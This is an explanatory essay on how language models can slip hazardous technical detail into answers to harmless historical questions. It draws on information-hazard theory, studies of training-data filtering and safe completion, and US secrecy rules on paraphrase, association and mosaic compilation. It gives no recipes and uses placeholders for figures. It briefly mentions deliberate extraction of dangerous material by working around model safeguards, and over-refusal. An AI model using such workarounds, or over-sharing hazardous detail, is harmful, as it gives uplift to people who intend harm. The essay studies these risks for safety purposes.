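# Hazardous Technical Detail in Language Models' Answers to Historical and Explanatory Questions

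## How an innocent question can draw a hazardous answer

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to write answers to questions. Many people use such models to read about history and science, such as how a weapons programme unfolded or why a chemical plant exploded. Some of these subjects involve hazardous details, meaning technical specifics that would make a harmful act easier to carry out, whether or not they are secret. A model may include such details in its explanation even though nobody asked for them and the explanation works without them. A benign question is one asked for a harmless reason, such as curiosity, study or storytelling.

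The person who asks a benign question does no harm with the answer and may not even notice the hazardous detail. The detail is still a concern because a model is likely to give much the same answer to anyone who words the question the same way, and because people paste answers into essays, forum posts and scripts. Many questions are also dual-use, meaning that a full answer could be used for harmless or harmful purposes and the asker's purpose is unclear.

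### Four levels of detail

Suppose a student asks a model why an explosion destroyed a munitions factory during a war. The factory and the accident are fictional. The answer can go to four depths:

- Event: In the third winter of the war an explosion levelled the drying house at the works and killed eleven people.
- Cause: The ministry had demanded more output, and the managers had shortened a cooling step to meet the target. A batch overheated.
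- Mechanism: The product gave off heat as it slowly broke down. A large, warm batch made heat faster than it lost it, so the temperature kept rising until the batch ignited.
- Parameters: The batch weighed [value], and the workers had cooled it to only [value] over [value] hours, when the safe limit was [value].

The student asked why the explosion happened, and the cause answers that. A reader who wonders why a shorter cooling step should matter also needs the mechanism. The parameters add nothing to either explanation. If the batch had been half the size, every statement about who pressed for output, who gave way and what followed would still be true. Someone who wanted to make the product, or to cause such an explosion on purpose, would find the numbers much more useful than the ministry's demands.

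Some historical questions depend on a figure. A historian may want to know, for example, whether the managers broke their own rules. Even then, the answer can be that the batch was far warmer than the plant's rules allowed, without giving the temperature. An engineer who designs cooling equipment may need the temperature itself, but that is a different question from the student's.

OpenAI (2025) drew a similar line in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Under that version, a model may give a general overview of an illegal drug and its dangers, but not the exact quantities, temperatures or durations for making it, and "there is no exception for informational or historical questions". In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation of the document around five values,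 though Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them philosophically and practically similar.

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) gives terms for what goes wrong at the lower levels. An information hazard is a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom classifies these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a weapon blueprint or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which creates a risk even without a detailed specification because a suitably prepared developer can work out the rest. Sometimes demonstrating that something is possible is enough to create the risk.

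The parameters in the factory example are a data hazard. The mechanism could be an idea hazard, but here it hardly is one, since any textbook on heat-producing reactions explains it. In other subjects, the mechanism may be the most valuable part of the answer. An explanation of why one obscure approach worked where several others had failed could save a competent reader years, even if it contained no numbers. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that explanation was among the tasks on which models were least consistently safe, which they attribute to the usefulness of mechanisms and failure modes. The four levels therefore show which parts of an answer are usually dangerous, but the degree of danger depends on the subject.

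Bostrom's definition covers only true information. A model can also make up a figure, and a reader without expertise usually cannot tell. A false figure gives an attacker no real help, but it can injure someone who relies on it.

### Why a model may go further than the question

The first cause is the training text. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. An accident inquiry or an engineer's memoir gives technical details alongside the story, so a model that has learned from many such documents will tend to include those details when it continues a story. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites earlier findings that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents and that models can learn from very short stretches of text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned from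 English documents that contained occasional French phrases, and researchers could still get basic French from it.

Rathi and Radford then tried to keep medical knowledge out of new models, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared deleting whole documents with deleting only the words and word fragments that a program had labelled as medical. Deleting words and fragments removed as much medical ability while doing less damage to the models' ability in biology, a neighbouring subject. Their largest model trained this way predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one thirtieth for whole-document deletion. The gap is consistent with the view that much of the medical knowledge was in documents mainly about other subjects, although the two methods also used different labelling programs.

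Developers cannot easily remove such material from the training data beforehand. Hazardous and harmless knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure (*Mark, Don't Erase*, 2026), so a list of forbidden words does not separate them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for knowledge related to biological threats that kept, without further review, every document containing no more than two terms from a list. About 92 per cent of the main training collection passed in this way, and a long narrative with one technical sentence could well pass too. Stricter screening also removes harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites an automatic classifier (software that labels text) that caught 98 per cent of the hazardous biology documents, but only 44 per cent of what it flagged was hazardous, and the filter removed more than 8 per cent of the training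 data.

Filtering hazardous information out of the training text can reduce a model's harmful capabilities, which is evidence that the hazardous detail in its answers comes from that text. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training text and trained new models from scratch. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 per cent, measured relative to random guessing.

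The way developers reward answers also encourages longer ones. After the initial training, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A program called the reward model learns to imitate their choices, and the language model learns to write what the reward model scores highly. Longer answers are over-represented among the preferred ones, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that this kind of training greatly amplifies a slight initial skew. People's own preference for length may be mild, as *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found it to be consistent but modest. The programs that stand in for people show stronger preferences in some respects. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that they favoured structured answers 89.5 per cent of the time and verbose ones 60.1 per cent of the time.

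This evidence bears on hazardous detail only indirectly. A longer answer is not necessarily more precise, and an exact value adds only a few words. The same programs also disagreed with human preferences more than half the time when judging vague answers, so training does not always reward precise answers over vague ones. Still, developers do ask for specifics. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a 2025 OpenAI study by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, gave the top mark for helpfulness among answers already judged safe to "clear, detailed, on-point guidance". If a model generally gives complete answers, there is no obvious reason it would stop doing so when the subject is a factory explosion.

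For years, developers mostly trained models to judge the question, answering acceptable requests in full and refusing the rest. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical information, one worded neutrally and one hinting at ill intent. OpenAI's o3 model, trained in this way, fully answered the neutral request and refused the other. Such a model has no reason to refuse a student's question about a wartime accident, and little in its training limits how much technical detail it gives in the answer. Yuan and colleagues list a request for a historical description of a bomb recipe as an example of a dual-use question. Judging requests by how they are worded also causes over-refusal, in which a model refuses a question it could have answered safely. OpenAI has since moved to safe completion, which trains a model to help as far as the safety policy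 allows and leave out the restricted detail.

The last cause is that an ordinary model keeps no record of where a fact came from, because training turns documents into billions of numerical settings without linking facts to their sources. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Cite Pretrain* that models can answer correctly and still invent their citations, and they cite earlier studies in which up to 91 per cent of references were invented. Models could learn to name the source of a passage they had memorised word for word, but rarely the source of a fact they had paraphrased or combined with others. Special training improved results by up to 30 percentage points, so the gap is partly due to how developers usually train models.

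Outside tools cannot reliably trace a model's answer to its source in the training text either. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) used other models to help write 3,537 encyclopaedia-style articles about things that do not exist, then trained nine language models further on them. They asked questions that only those articles could answer and tested whether tools could identify the source of each answer. The best tool placed a correct source among its top ten candidates 52 per cent of the time, against 37 per cent for the strongest standard search method. The models in that test were small and the candidate articles were all known. Tracing a figure to one page among the billions in a commercial model's training text is much harder.

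The missing record matters most when a careful source left something out. A popular historian may omit a figure on purpose because an editor objected or a government asked. The published text usually doesn't show that anything was omitted. If the figure appears in another training document, the model can include it when retelling the popular account, reversing the decision to omit it without any record of that decision.

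### Secrecy, publication and intent

Secret information and hazardous information are different categories, though people often treat them as the same. Security classification is a government's formal decision to keep information secret, and it covers many things, such as a negotiating position, that would help nobody build a weapon. Much hazardous detail was never secret. Manufacturers, for example, publish the conditions under which their products become dangerous so that customers can avoid them. In the factory example, the missing values would be equally useful to a person with bad intentions whether they came from a classified file or a public inquest.

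Published information can be hard to find. Anyone may read a value in the appendix of an eighty-year-old inquiry, but they first have to know that the inquiry exists, get hold of it and recognise which figure matters. A model's answer can remove all of that work. Bostrom calls part of this danger an attention hazard. An adversary faces a vast search among possible ways of doing harm, so drawing attention to an especially potent idea or piece of data raises the risk even when it is already known. Bostrom also points out that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide something may conclude that it is worth having, which is a reason for a model to leave a value out without announcing that it is doing so.

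Researchers and developers disagree about whether models should withhold published facts. *SafeSci* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a large set of safety tests for scientific questions, adopted the working hypothesis that a model should not refuse information already available on public websites or in public datasets. The aim was to stop models from refusing legitimate scientific questions merely because a toxic substance came up. The rule seems right for a fact that one ordinary search would reveal, but it also covers a fact in a forgotten appendix. OpenAI's 2025 rules were stricter about personal data and said a model should withhold private information about people "even if the information is available somewhere online". They were more relaxed about text that a user had pasted in, on the ground that reworking it adds little risk when the user already has it. That reasoning suggests that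 uplift, the increase in a person's ability to do harm compared with what they could do from other sources, is a better test than publication. A related dispute concerns the mosaic effect, the claim that individually harmless facts can reveal something harmful when combined.

Accidental over-sharing also differs from deliberate extraction, in which a person disguises a request or works around a model's safeguards to get dangerous material. Extraction has its own large literature and needs different measurements, because a defence against attackers has to hold against the most ingenious of them. Measurements of accidental over-sharing need to capture how models answer ordinary questions from ordinary people.

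### Secrecy systems as a comparison

Governments faced a version of this problem long before language models existed, when they wanted to publish histories of their weapons programmes and open old archives without revealing certain technical facts. Classification officers, who apply security classification, had to decide how much technical detail a history could include before it became a set of instructions. Some of the resulting rules deal with paraphrase and with telling links between facts, both of which a model produces. The comparison is limited because the officer, unlike a model, works from marked documents and can ask where a fact came from. Secrecy also protects diplomatic and military interests that have little to do with public safety, so a government's refusal to release a fact is weak evidence that the fact is dangerous.

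There are several kinds of evidence. Secrecy rules show what officials feared. Cases of disclosure show how technical detail gets out through histories and archives, but not how often. Audits of declassified records measure how often human reviewers let such detail through. To study models, researchers can grade their answers to prepared questions or run automatic classifiers over real conversations. The second method captures what people really ask, but the grading is less careful. Neither method shows whether an extra detail changes what a person can do. Experiments that compare people working with and without a model's help test this directly.

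## How secrecy rules treat restated and associated facts

The United States has two overlapping secrecy systems. A presidential order covers national security information in general, from military plans to diplomacy, while the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers nuclear weapons and nuclear material. Both must handle texts that nobody has marked yet, such as a history an official has just written from secret files.

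The general rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526, Classified National Security Information* (2009), which President Barack Obama signed that December and which remains in force. The Congressional Research Service (2025) treated it as the current guidance in December 2025. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, reported that an appeals panel upheld the secrecy of a 1963 telegram under the order in the first half of 2026. ISOO had announced no replacement in its notices up to 4 November 2026.

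### Original and derivative classification

Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information needs protection. An official may make that decision only if four conditions hold:

- The official has original classification authority, which the President, the Vice President and designated agency heads hold and may delegate in writing.
- The government owns, produced or controls the information.
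- The information belongs to one of eight subject categories, such as weapons systems or the development of weapons of mass destruction.
- The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Officials must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. They also may not classify information to hide violations of the law or to spare an agency embarrassment.

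Derivative classification comes after original classification. It means "incorporating, paraphrasing, restating, or generating in new form information that is already classified", and marking the new text to match its source. Simply copying the information does not count. Nearly all classification is derivative. Price (2017), in *Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President*, relayed official figures of 39,240 original decisions and 55,206,368 derivative ones for fiscal year 2016, or about 1,400 derivative decisions for each original one.

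A paraphrase has the same classification as its source because classification applies to the fact rather than the wording. The White House order defines information as any knowledge that people can communicate, whatever its physical form. If rewording removed the classification, anyone with access could declassify a file by summarising it. Suppose the fictional munitions factory had been a government plant, and an internal report on the explosion marked the paragraph with the safe temperature as Secret and the paragraph about the managers' haste as unclassified. An analyst may retell the second paragraph freely. If the analyst rewrites the first in plainer words, or converts the temperature to another scale, a reader still learns the limit, so the new paragraph is Secret too.

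The analyst needs no original classification authority to do this, but must respect the original decision. Staff who think the decision was wrong can challenge it formally, but cannot drop the marking on their own. Someone who draws on several secret sources must list them with the new text and apply the longest of their secrecy periods.

### Classification guides and source markings

The analyst can find the original decision in the source document or in a classification guide. Agencies must show which portions of a document are classified and at what level, often paragraph by paragraph. In a classification guide, an official with original authority lists the elements of a subject that staff must classify, with a level and a duration for each.

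For the invented factory, a guide might list the plant's existence and the death toll as unclassified and the temperature limit as Secret for 25 years. Entries like these can allow an official historian to publish the cause of an accident but leave out its technical parameters. Soon after Obama signed the order, the Federation of American Scientists counted more than two thousand guides in use and described them as the "detailed operating instructions" of the system.

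The order also directs writers to move secret information into a separate classified addendum, whenever practicable, if it makes up a small part of an otherwise unclassified document. The public can then read the rest. Safe completion in language models similarly aims to provide the harmless part of an answer and withhold the hazardous detail.

The Energy Department's rule for nuclear information is stricter about evidence. eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, as it stood in August 2026, requires staff to base a decision to classify on an approved guide or a source document with marked portions. They may use only a guide to lower a text's level of secrecy. Agencies must also restrict the department's guides to people who need them, even when the guides are not secret, probably because a list of details to leave out would show an outsider which details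 matter. Developers who write detailed safety policies for their models face the same difficulty.

### When a link between harmless facts is secret

Guides and markings work best for facts that are sensitive in themselves. Some facts become sensitive only through an association, a link between two facts that reveals something neither reveals alone. Quist (1993), a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee, explained the principles in *Security Classification of Information*. Its ninth chapter, which FAS hosts online as *Classification of Associations of Information*, covers items that anyone may know about until they are linked to a particular project.

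For example, a distribution list can make an unclassified technical report secret. The report's text and the name of a secret project's manager are each harmless alone. But if the manager is listed as a recipient, a reader can infer that the project has an interest in the report's subject. If that interest is secret, the report becomes secret too.

A person's career can reveal a secret project in the same way. If a consultant has worked only in one narrow specialty, their name on a contract may reveal what the contract is for. A record of an expert's visit to a secret site can also reveal the work done there, which is why visitors to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, often travelled under assumed names. Quist also cites a document that one person wrote and another published under their own name, because the true author's name would have made it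 secret.

The last example shows that the secrecy of a text can depend on who issues it. Quist gives this as one reason why the United States sometimes keeps a fact secret after another country has published it. The foreign publication shows only that the fact is true, but publication by an American weapons programme would also show that the programme found it useful. Removing the programme's name does not always solve the problem. Quist advises withholding information whose security use is reasonably obvious, no matter who would publish it.

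The chapter relies on a 1982 executive order that is no longer in force, but the nuclear rules still cover classification by association. eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the opening part of the Energy Department regulation, lists it among the subjects covered. Quist treats association separately from compilation, which is the orderly gathering of existing facts from many sources into one document. Section 1.7(e) of the current executive order has its own test for compilation.

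Association is relevant to language models because historical explanations consist largely of links between facts. A student who asks why a programme recruited a certain scientist wants to know how the scientist's work met the programme's needs. A model may supply that connection by combining a biography with a technical paper, even if neither mentions it. The link is a hazardous detail only if it points to a method that works. Most of Quist's examples, though, concern what a government wants to hide about its own interests, and a reader who learns that an expert once visited a laboratory has gained little ability to hurt anyone.

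### Restricted Data and the "born secret" doctrine

Under Executive Order 13526, information is open until an official classifies it, and the order covers only information that the US government owns, produced or controls. The order leaves Restricted Data, a legal category of nuclear information, to the Atomic Energy Act. Restricted Data is secret unless officials have declassified it. The eCFR defines it as "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except what officials have removed from the category.

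The definition applies regardless of who produced the data or whether anyone has marked it as secret, so lawyers and historians call such information "born secret". New information that fits the definition is presumed secret until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification rules on it. Information covered by the definition also does not become public automatically with age, unlike most other classified records of lasting historical value, which do after 25 years.

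A published fact can still be legally secret. Under the eCFR text, an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify Restricted Data, though officials will consider declassifying it if the disclosure is sufficiently authoritative or credible. The director may also classify new information in a subject area that officials have already declassified, but not if that information is already widespread in the open literature.

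The department's powers over private individuals are narrower than the phrase "born secret" suggests. When people in the United States generate information without a government contract, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must personally determine in writing whether it is Restricted Data. An older version of the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also required the department to publish a notice whenever it classified such information. Because the present rule contains both a general presumption of secrecy and a special procedure for private work, it can be read to mean either that a private physicist's discovery is secret from the moment it exists and the Secretary merely confirms this, or that it becomes secret only when the Secretary signs. The courts have not finally settled whether the Constitution allows the first, broader reading, since the government dropped its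 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive* before an appeals court had ruled.

Applying the doctrine to text written by a language model raises the same dispute. The regulation's definitions mention neither software nor machine-written text. The argument for including such text starts with the words "all data", which make no exception for facts that came from a machine. The rule also applies to any person who generates information that might be Restricted Data. "Person" includes companies and any "other entity", so an official could argue that the developer, or the user who asked for the text, had generated it.

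The argument against applying the rule to a model's answers is practical. A model is not an individual, a company or an institution, and it is unclear whether a developer "generates" an answer that none of its staff has read. The Secretary cannot issue a written decision on each of millions of private answers. Much of what a model repeats also comes from public documents, and although a published fact stays in the category, it is odd to treat the model's sentence as a new secret. It is also doubtful whether a false figure that the model made up is data about a weapon at all.

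The definition supports inclusion more strongly than the procedure does, and recent government guidance on AI does not settle the matter. In a March 2026 notice, ISOO (2026) confirmed that Executive Order 13526 applies when agencies use AI systems and barred staff from entering classified information into systems connected to the internet, but the notice contains no rule on the status of the output. If an official uses an approved system to summarise a secret report, the order's definition of derivative classification seems to cover the summary, because the source is known and the official can mark the result, whereas a public model's answer to a student has no such source.

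Settling the legal question would not show which answers are dangerous, since a hazardous detail about a chemical process falls outside Restricted Data altogether.

### The policy of not commenting

Legally secret facts can appear in print. The Energy Department's rule, in the current eCFR text, forbids anyone with access to Restricted Data to confirm or expand upon the accuracy or secrecy of such information in open publications. A comment from someone who knows the facts can do more damage than the publication, because it shows which claims are correct.

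The Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014) defines a comment as any activity that would help a person without access to classified information find it or confirm that it is accurate or secret. Reading an unmarked article does not count. Staff may collect publications on a broad subject, but not a set limited to those that contain classified information, since the selection would identify them. They may cite a well-known book that is mostly unclassified if the reference does not lead to the secret passage. They may not note in the margin that a passage is correct.

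An official who answers nine questions and says "no comment" to the tenth can also reveal that the tenth concerned a secret. The bulletin therefore recommends a uniform reply to any question in a classified subject area, such as "We do not comment on this type of information." It also warns that wiping a computer after an employee has opened such a document may draw attention to the document. The department can make exceptions, for instance when public health or safety requires it to discuss what has been published.

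A model that answers most questions freely and refuses a few has a similar problem, but its developers cannot copy the department's solution in full. Refusing every question on a subject would be over-refusal on a large scale, and would keep a student from learning why an accident happened. It would be better for the model to keep its whole answer at the level of cause or mechanism, so that there is no obvious gap where a figure was left out.

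The policy also limits what outsiders can learn about models. A researcher who finds a suspicious nuclear figure in a model's answer cannot expect an official to say publicly whether it is correct, and the official's silence is not evidence either way. In public studies of this subject, researchers therefore have to judge how specific or worrying an answer looks, often without being able to establish whether it is true.

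### What the officer has and the model lacks

Most of an officer's work on restated text depends on knowing the source. An officer with a marked report can find the relevant paragraph, check the guide and carry the marking over. Text from the internet is also subject to this process, because an employee with access who puts possibly secret nuclear information from an open publication into a new document must have that document reviewed.

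A public model answering from memory has no guide to consult unless its developer has trained it on a written policy or supplied one. The facts it learned also have no markings or reliable record of their source, so it can make little use of the rule that a paraphrase inherits its source's status. The reason for the rule still applies, because rewording a dangerous figure does not make it safe. The comparison fits better when a user or an agency gives the model a marked document with the question, since the markings can then guide the answer.

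In ordinary use, a model is closer to an official making an original decision. It has to judge from the content alone whether a detail could cause harm, and how. The government reserves that judgement for a limited number of people, requires them to train every year, and recorded fewer than 40,000 such decisions in 2016. A popular model would have to make this judgement far more often, with no specialist to ask. One advantage it has over the official is that it can usually leave a parameter out of an explanation without determining the parameter's legal status.

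Even the officer does not always have these advantages in practice. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) reports that inspectors examined nine classification guides from three agencies and found all but one deficient in some respect. Two did not give a level of secrecy for each element, although the rules require one. Three gave no specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the reader. Another agency's guide met the requirements, but none of the employees the inspectors interviewed used it or even knew it existed.

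The inspectors also reviewed 161 classified documents from five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34 per cent. The most common problem was that documents citing "multiple sources" lacked the list of sources that lets a later reader trace a restated fact. The sample was small, and four of the five agencies mainly used secrets that others had produced, so these figures do not give a government-wide error rate. Most of the errors described were also in paperwork, and whether a document is marked correctly does not show whether it is stored securely or contains anything dangerous.

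Officials also err by classifying too much. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) listed overclassification and the lack of standardisation among the board's main concerns, even though the order tells officials not to classify information when they are in significant doubt. The board, which advises the President and Congress on declassification, also heard how one intelligence agency had turned its consolidated guide into a searchable online tool for its staff. Such a tool makes the rules easier to find, but an agency still has to check the resulting documents to see whether people apply them correctly.

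## Whether harmless facts can add up to a hazard

A classification officer can check one paragraph against a guide, but officials in the United States have disagreed since the 1950s about whether a document that compiles hundreds of public facts can be secret when none of those facts is. This dispute, over the mosaic effect, matters for language models because an explanation of a historical event is largely a compilation of published facts. Unless harmless facts always stay harmless when combined, a developer can't rely on checking each fact separately, because the whole answer could be hazardous even if no single sentence in it is.

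### Quist's case against classifying compilations

Quist's *Classification of Compilations of Information* contains the most thorough argument against keeping compilations secret. It is the tenth chapter of the book whose ninth chapter covers associations, and it closely follows a report of the same name that Quist (1991) wrote for the Energy Department.

The argument concerns plain compilations, in which the compiler arranges existing information and adds nothing. Quist's examples include a map of land ownership drawn from public records, a table of road distances between cities and an alphabetical directory of residents. These are convenient, and a clerk could prepare any of them. Under Quist's rule, officials should not classify a plain compilation if all its components, including any information the context reveals, are unclassified.

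The rule follows from what classification officers call the keystone principle, under which officials must not divide secret information into parts that are all unclassified. Quist compares the secret to a photograph cut into puzzle pieces. If the whole picture is secret, at least one key piece must be secret too, so that nobody can assemble the picture from the rest. So if every piece really is harmless, the assembled picture is too. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, had already told its staff in 1958 that "a compilation of unclassified information is unclassified".

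Quist also argues that combining unclassified facts causes no damage, based on how the government classifies information. Officials assign one of three levels according to how much damage disclosure could cause, and an unclassified fact is by definition one whose release causes none. Quist reasons that the total damage from releasing any number of these facts is therefore also zero.

Nobody guards unclassified facts, so a hostile government can compile the same list from them. Classifying the list then costs money without keeping it secret, and makes the markings that do protect something less credible.

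None of this rules out harmless facts combining into a harmful one. For example, a four-digit locker code, 4271, can be split between two cards, with a random number, 6805, on one and 7466 on the other. Neither card alone narrows down the code, but the two numbers add up to 14271, and dropping the leading digit gives the code.

The keystone principle is compatible with this example because it requires officials to keep at least one of the cards secret. Quist accordingly treats a compilation that reveals a secret as evidence that someone earlier failed to classify an item that should have been secret. To avoid this mistake, according to Quist's chapter, an officer must assume that every reader is an expert who already knows all the related information the government has released.

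The argument that adds up the damage from each fact is weaker. Releasing one card does no damage while the other is secret, but it lets readers open the locker once the other is public. Damages can be added up only if each stays the same whatever else readers know. Quist avoids this problem by defining an unclassified fact in a way that assumes the officer has already considered every combination of facts, which is the hard part of the job.

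Quist concedes in a footnote that the sum can also fail when officials weigh risks against benefits. Suppose releasing any one of ten reports has a risk of 1 and a benefit of 2, but all ten teach the public the same lesson. Each release looks worthwhile on its own, yet releasing all ten has a risk of 10 and a benefit of only 2. A model's answer could have the same problem if it includes ten technical asides, each of which seems to make the story slightly clearer.

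### Section 1.7(e) and the 1959 guidance

The current rules allow what the keystone principle rules out. Under section 1.7(e) of Obama's Executive Order 13526, officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets two conditions:

- The association or relationship meets the order's usual standards for classification, including the one on damage.
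- The individual items do not otherwise reveal it.

A table of road distances fails the second condition, because every distance is in the sources. A list of a ministry's research titles might meet both, if it showed a shift towards a new kind of weapon that no single title revealed. Quist discusses such lists and would classify some of the titles instead of the list. Under section 1.7(e), only the list is secret, so anyone who collects the open titles can rebuild it. Quist's rule makes some titles secret, so the public can't see them even when they would have appeared alone.

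Like the rest of the order, section 1.7(e) applies only to government information, so it does not stop a private historian from compiling the same facts from public sources.

A 1959 Atomic Energy Commission bulletin, quoted by Quist, warned that apparently unclassified data could reveal a secret through association or by disclosing a significant quantity or rate. One shipping record may show only a small amount of material, but a year of such records shows how much a programme is producing. The commission's remedy was to classify enough of the individual records that nobody could work out a revealing number from the rest. An officer therefore could not judge a record by its content alone. This is a middle position, because it accepts that small facts can add up to a secret but, like Quist, applies the classification to the individual facts.

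The commission had not always taken this view. In a 1950 letter, which Quist gives as an example of improper classification, it told a contractor to protect files of less secret documents as Top Secret if someone could combine the documents to calculate Top Secret information.

Quist suspects that the Defense Department relied on secret compilations partly because of how it marked documents. Staff who judge a text paragraph by paragraph may overlook what the paragraphs reveal together, and then have to classify the whole text to correct the error. Quist admits that this is an oversimplification. Software that labels a model's answer one sentence at a time could also overlook what the sentences reveal together.

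In a dozen instructions issued in July 2008, the US Navy told staff to consider classification by compilation when they updated their guides, because its networks and websites held so much data. The Federation of American Scientists, which reported the change, called the practice disputed and open to misuse because it is even more subjective than ordinary classification.

### The missile-silo puzzle

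Quist cites a hypothetical case from a 1982 article by E. Smith, in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 together are secret. The case raises the question of whether 23 locations, or 499, should be secret.

The number of locations alone is a poor basis for deciding when a list should be secret. If adding one open location to an open list always leaves the list open, then a list of all 500 is open too. To avoid this, the guide needs a cut-off, a number of locations at which the list becomes secret. Some real guides protected a "substantially complete" list of certain communications equipment, and Quist asks whether that meant 75 per cent or 99. An employee who picks a figure is making an original classification decision, usually without the authority to do so. A cut-off is also easy to defeat by accident. If it were 400, two offices could each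 publish a different half of the list without breaking the rule.

Quist's rule needs no cut-off for lists. If the full list is dangerous, some locations must be secret individually, and it was a mistake to treat every one as unclassified. The number of secret locations follows from the 1959 guidance. If a list of N locations becomes revealing once a reader has k of them, at most k − 1 can be open, so at least N − k + 1 must be secret. If 400 of 500 locations are revealing, at least 101 must be secret. If only the complete list is dangerous, one is enough. The rule is consistent, but officials would have to choose which silos to conceal and then manage to conceal them.

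Under section 1.7(e), the status of a list depends on what it reveals that a single location does not, so the puzzle has no answer until someone states what that is. The secret might be that the list is complete, because a reader would then know that there are no more silos to look for. A reader couldn't learn this from an unlabelled list of 499, but would come very close if the same list were headed "all but one". Or the secret might be a pattern in how the military spaces its silos, which 23 neighbouring locations could reveal even if 200 scattered ones did not.

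Counting technical details is a poor way to judge how hazardous a model's answer is. Although twenty harmless details may create no hazard together, two may be enough if the reader can learn from one how to use the other.

### Mosaic arguments in court

American courts meet this dispute mainly when an agency refuses to release records requested under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 1 of the act protects properly classified information. In its guide to that exemption, the Department of Justice distinguishes compilation arguments from mosaic arguments. A compilation argument concerns a relationship that government records reveal when read together, while a mosaic argument concerns what a reader could learn by combining a government record with public information. In a 2017 case, for example, the court accepted the State Department's argument that an expert on American diplomacy could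 use a gap in an alphabetical list to predict the missing country.

Early rulings on compilations were mixed. Quist describes a 1976 case in which a federal court ordered the Defense Department to release the unclassified titles in an index of research reports, although the department believed the index as a whole revealed the direction of its research. In 1987, an appeals court accepted the compilation argument for the department's research bulletins but sent the case back to the lower court, partly to establish whether many of the entries were also in a catalogue available at public libraries.

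In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a reporter asked for ratings of all 168 major Army combat units. Under an Army regulation, a single unit's ratings were unclassified. The trial court ordered the Army to release them all, reasoning that different people could request them one unit at a time. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt and refused the requests. The appeals court sided with the Army, which by then had changed its regulation to make even a single unit's ratings Confidential, as the keystone principle would have required from the start.

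Judges now give agencies considerable latitude. According to the Department of Justice, courts accept that any prediction of harm to national security is somewhat speculative. One court ruled in 1998 that the result of combining the facts need not be self-evident.

David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, criticised this latitude in a 2005 study of the mosaic theory. According to a summary by the Yale Law Journal, which published the study, he found that agencies used the theory more aggressively after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In a 2005 interview for WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, Pozen accepted that harmless information can become more dangerous in context, but objected that the argument could cover almost anything. An agency need only claim that an unknown adversary might use a record in some unknown way, which is "pretty much impossible to rebut". The argument therefore appeals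 to agencies that have no better reason to withhold a record. Pozen's worst example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, in which the government closed a whole class of deportation hearings without examining each one. The court deferred even though it could not see the supposed mosaic itself.

Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, distinguished two uses of the theory. It is uncontroversial as a statement about the world, but people usually offer it as an argument in a dispute over information. The locker cards prove the statement about the world, but they do not show that any particular record is like one of those cards.

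One reply to Pozen is that agencies know more than judges about what their adversaries can work out. Pozen agreed that courts should defer to plausible arguments from agencies, but only after examining them. By 2005 the government had lost only one mosaic argument in a freedom-of-information case. This is weaker evidence of abuse than it seems because, as Pozen noted, the government wins most national security cases of any kind.

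The government's one loss suggests that courts can test such claims. In *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, a reporter asked for summary statistics on the FBI's use of search warrants that did not require immediate notice to the target. The government argued that adversaries could use the statistics to adjust their methods. The court analysed this claim itself, found it too weak and ordered the government to release the figures.

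An agency could also test a mosaic argument by giving the open records to analysts who do not know the secret and seeing whether they find it. The FBI seems to have tried something like this. Williams, a federal appeals judge, recounted in a 2019 opinion that the FBI's director had written in 1982 about a test called Operation Mosaic. In *Operation Mosaic*, Gradecki (2016) asked the FBI for its records of the test, and the FBI replied that it had no matching records. By Gradecki's account, the FBI used documents it had already released and concluded that someone could combine them to learn protected information, such as an informant's identity, but it had never published any details or results.

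Williams's opinion concerned another request for FBI records about the theory. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019), the FBI had not sufficiently explained how it handled the request, including how it knew that certain files no longer existed. The Operation Mosaic test is weak evidence for the theory because, without the records, nobody outside the FBI can check what the analysts knew beforehand or how often they failed.

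### How permitted answers can reveal a withheld one

Database designers face a simpler version of the problem, in which they can calculate exactly what a set of answers reveals. Inference control limits a database's answers so that users cannot work out a protected value from the answers they receive.

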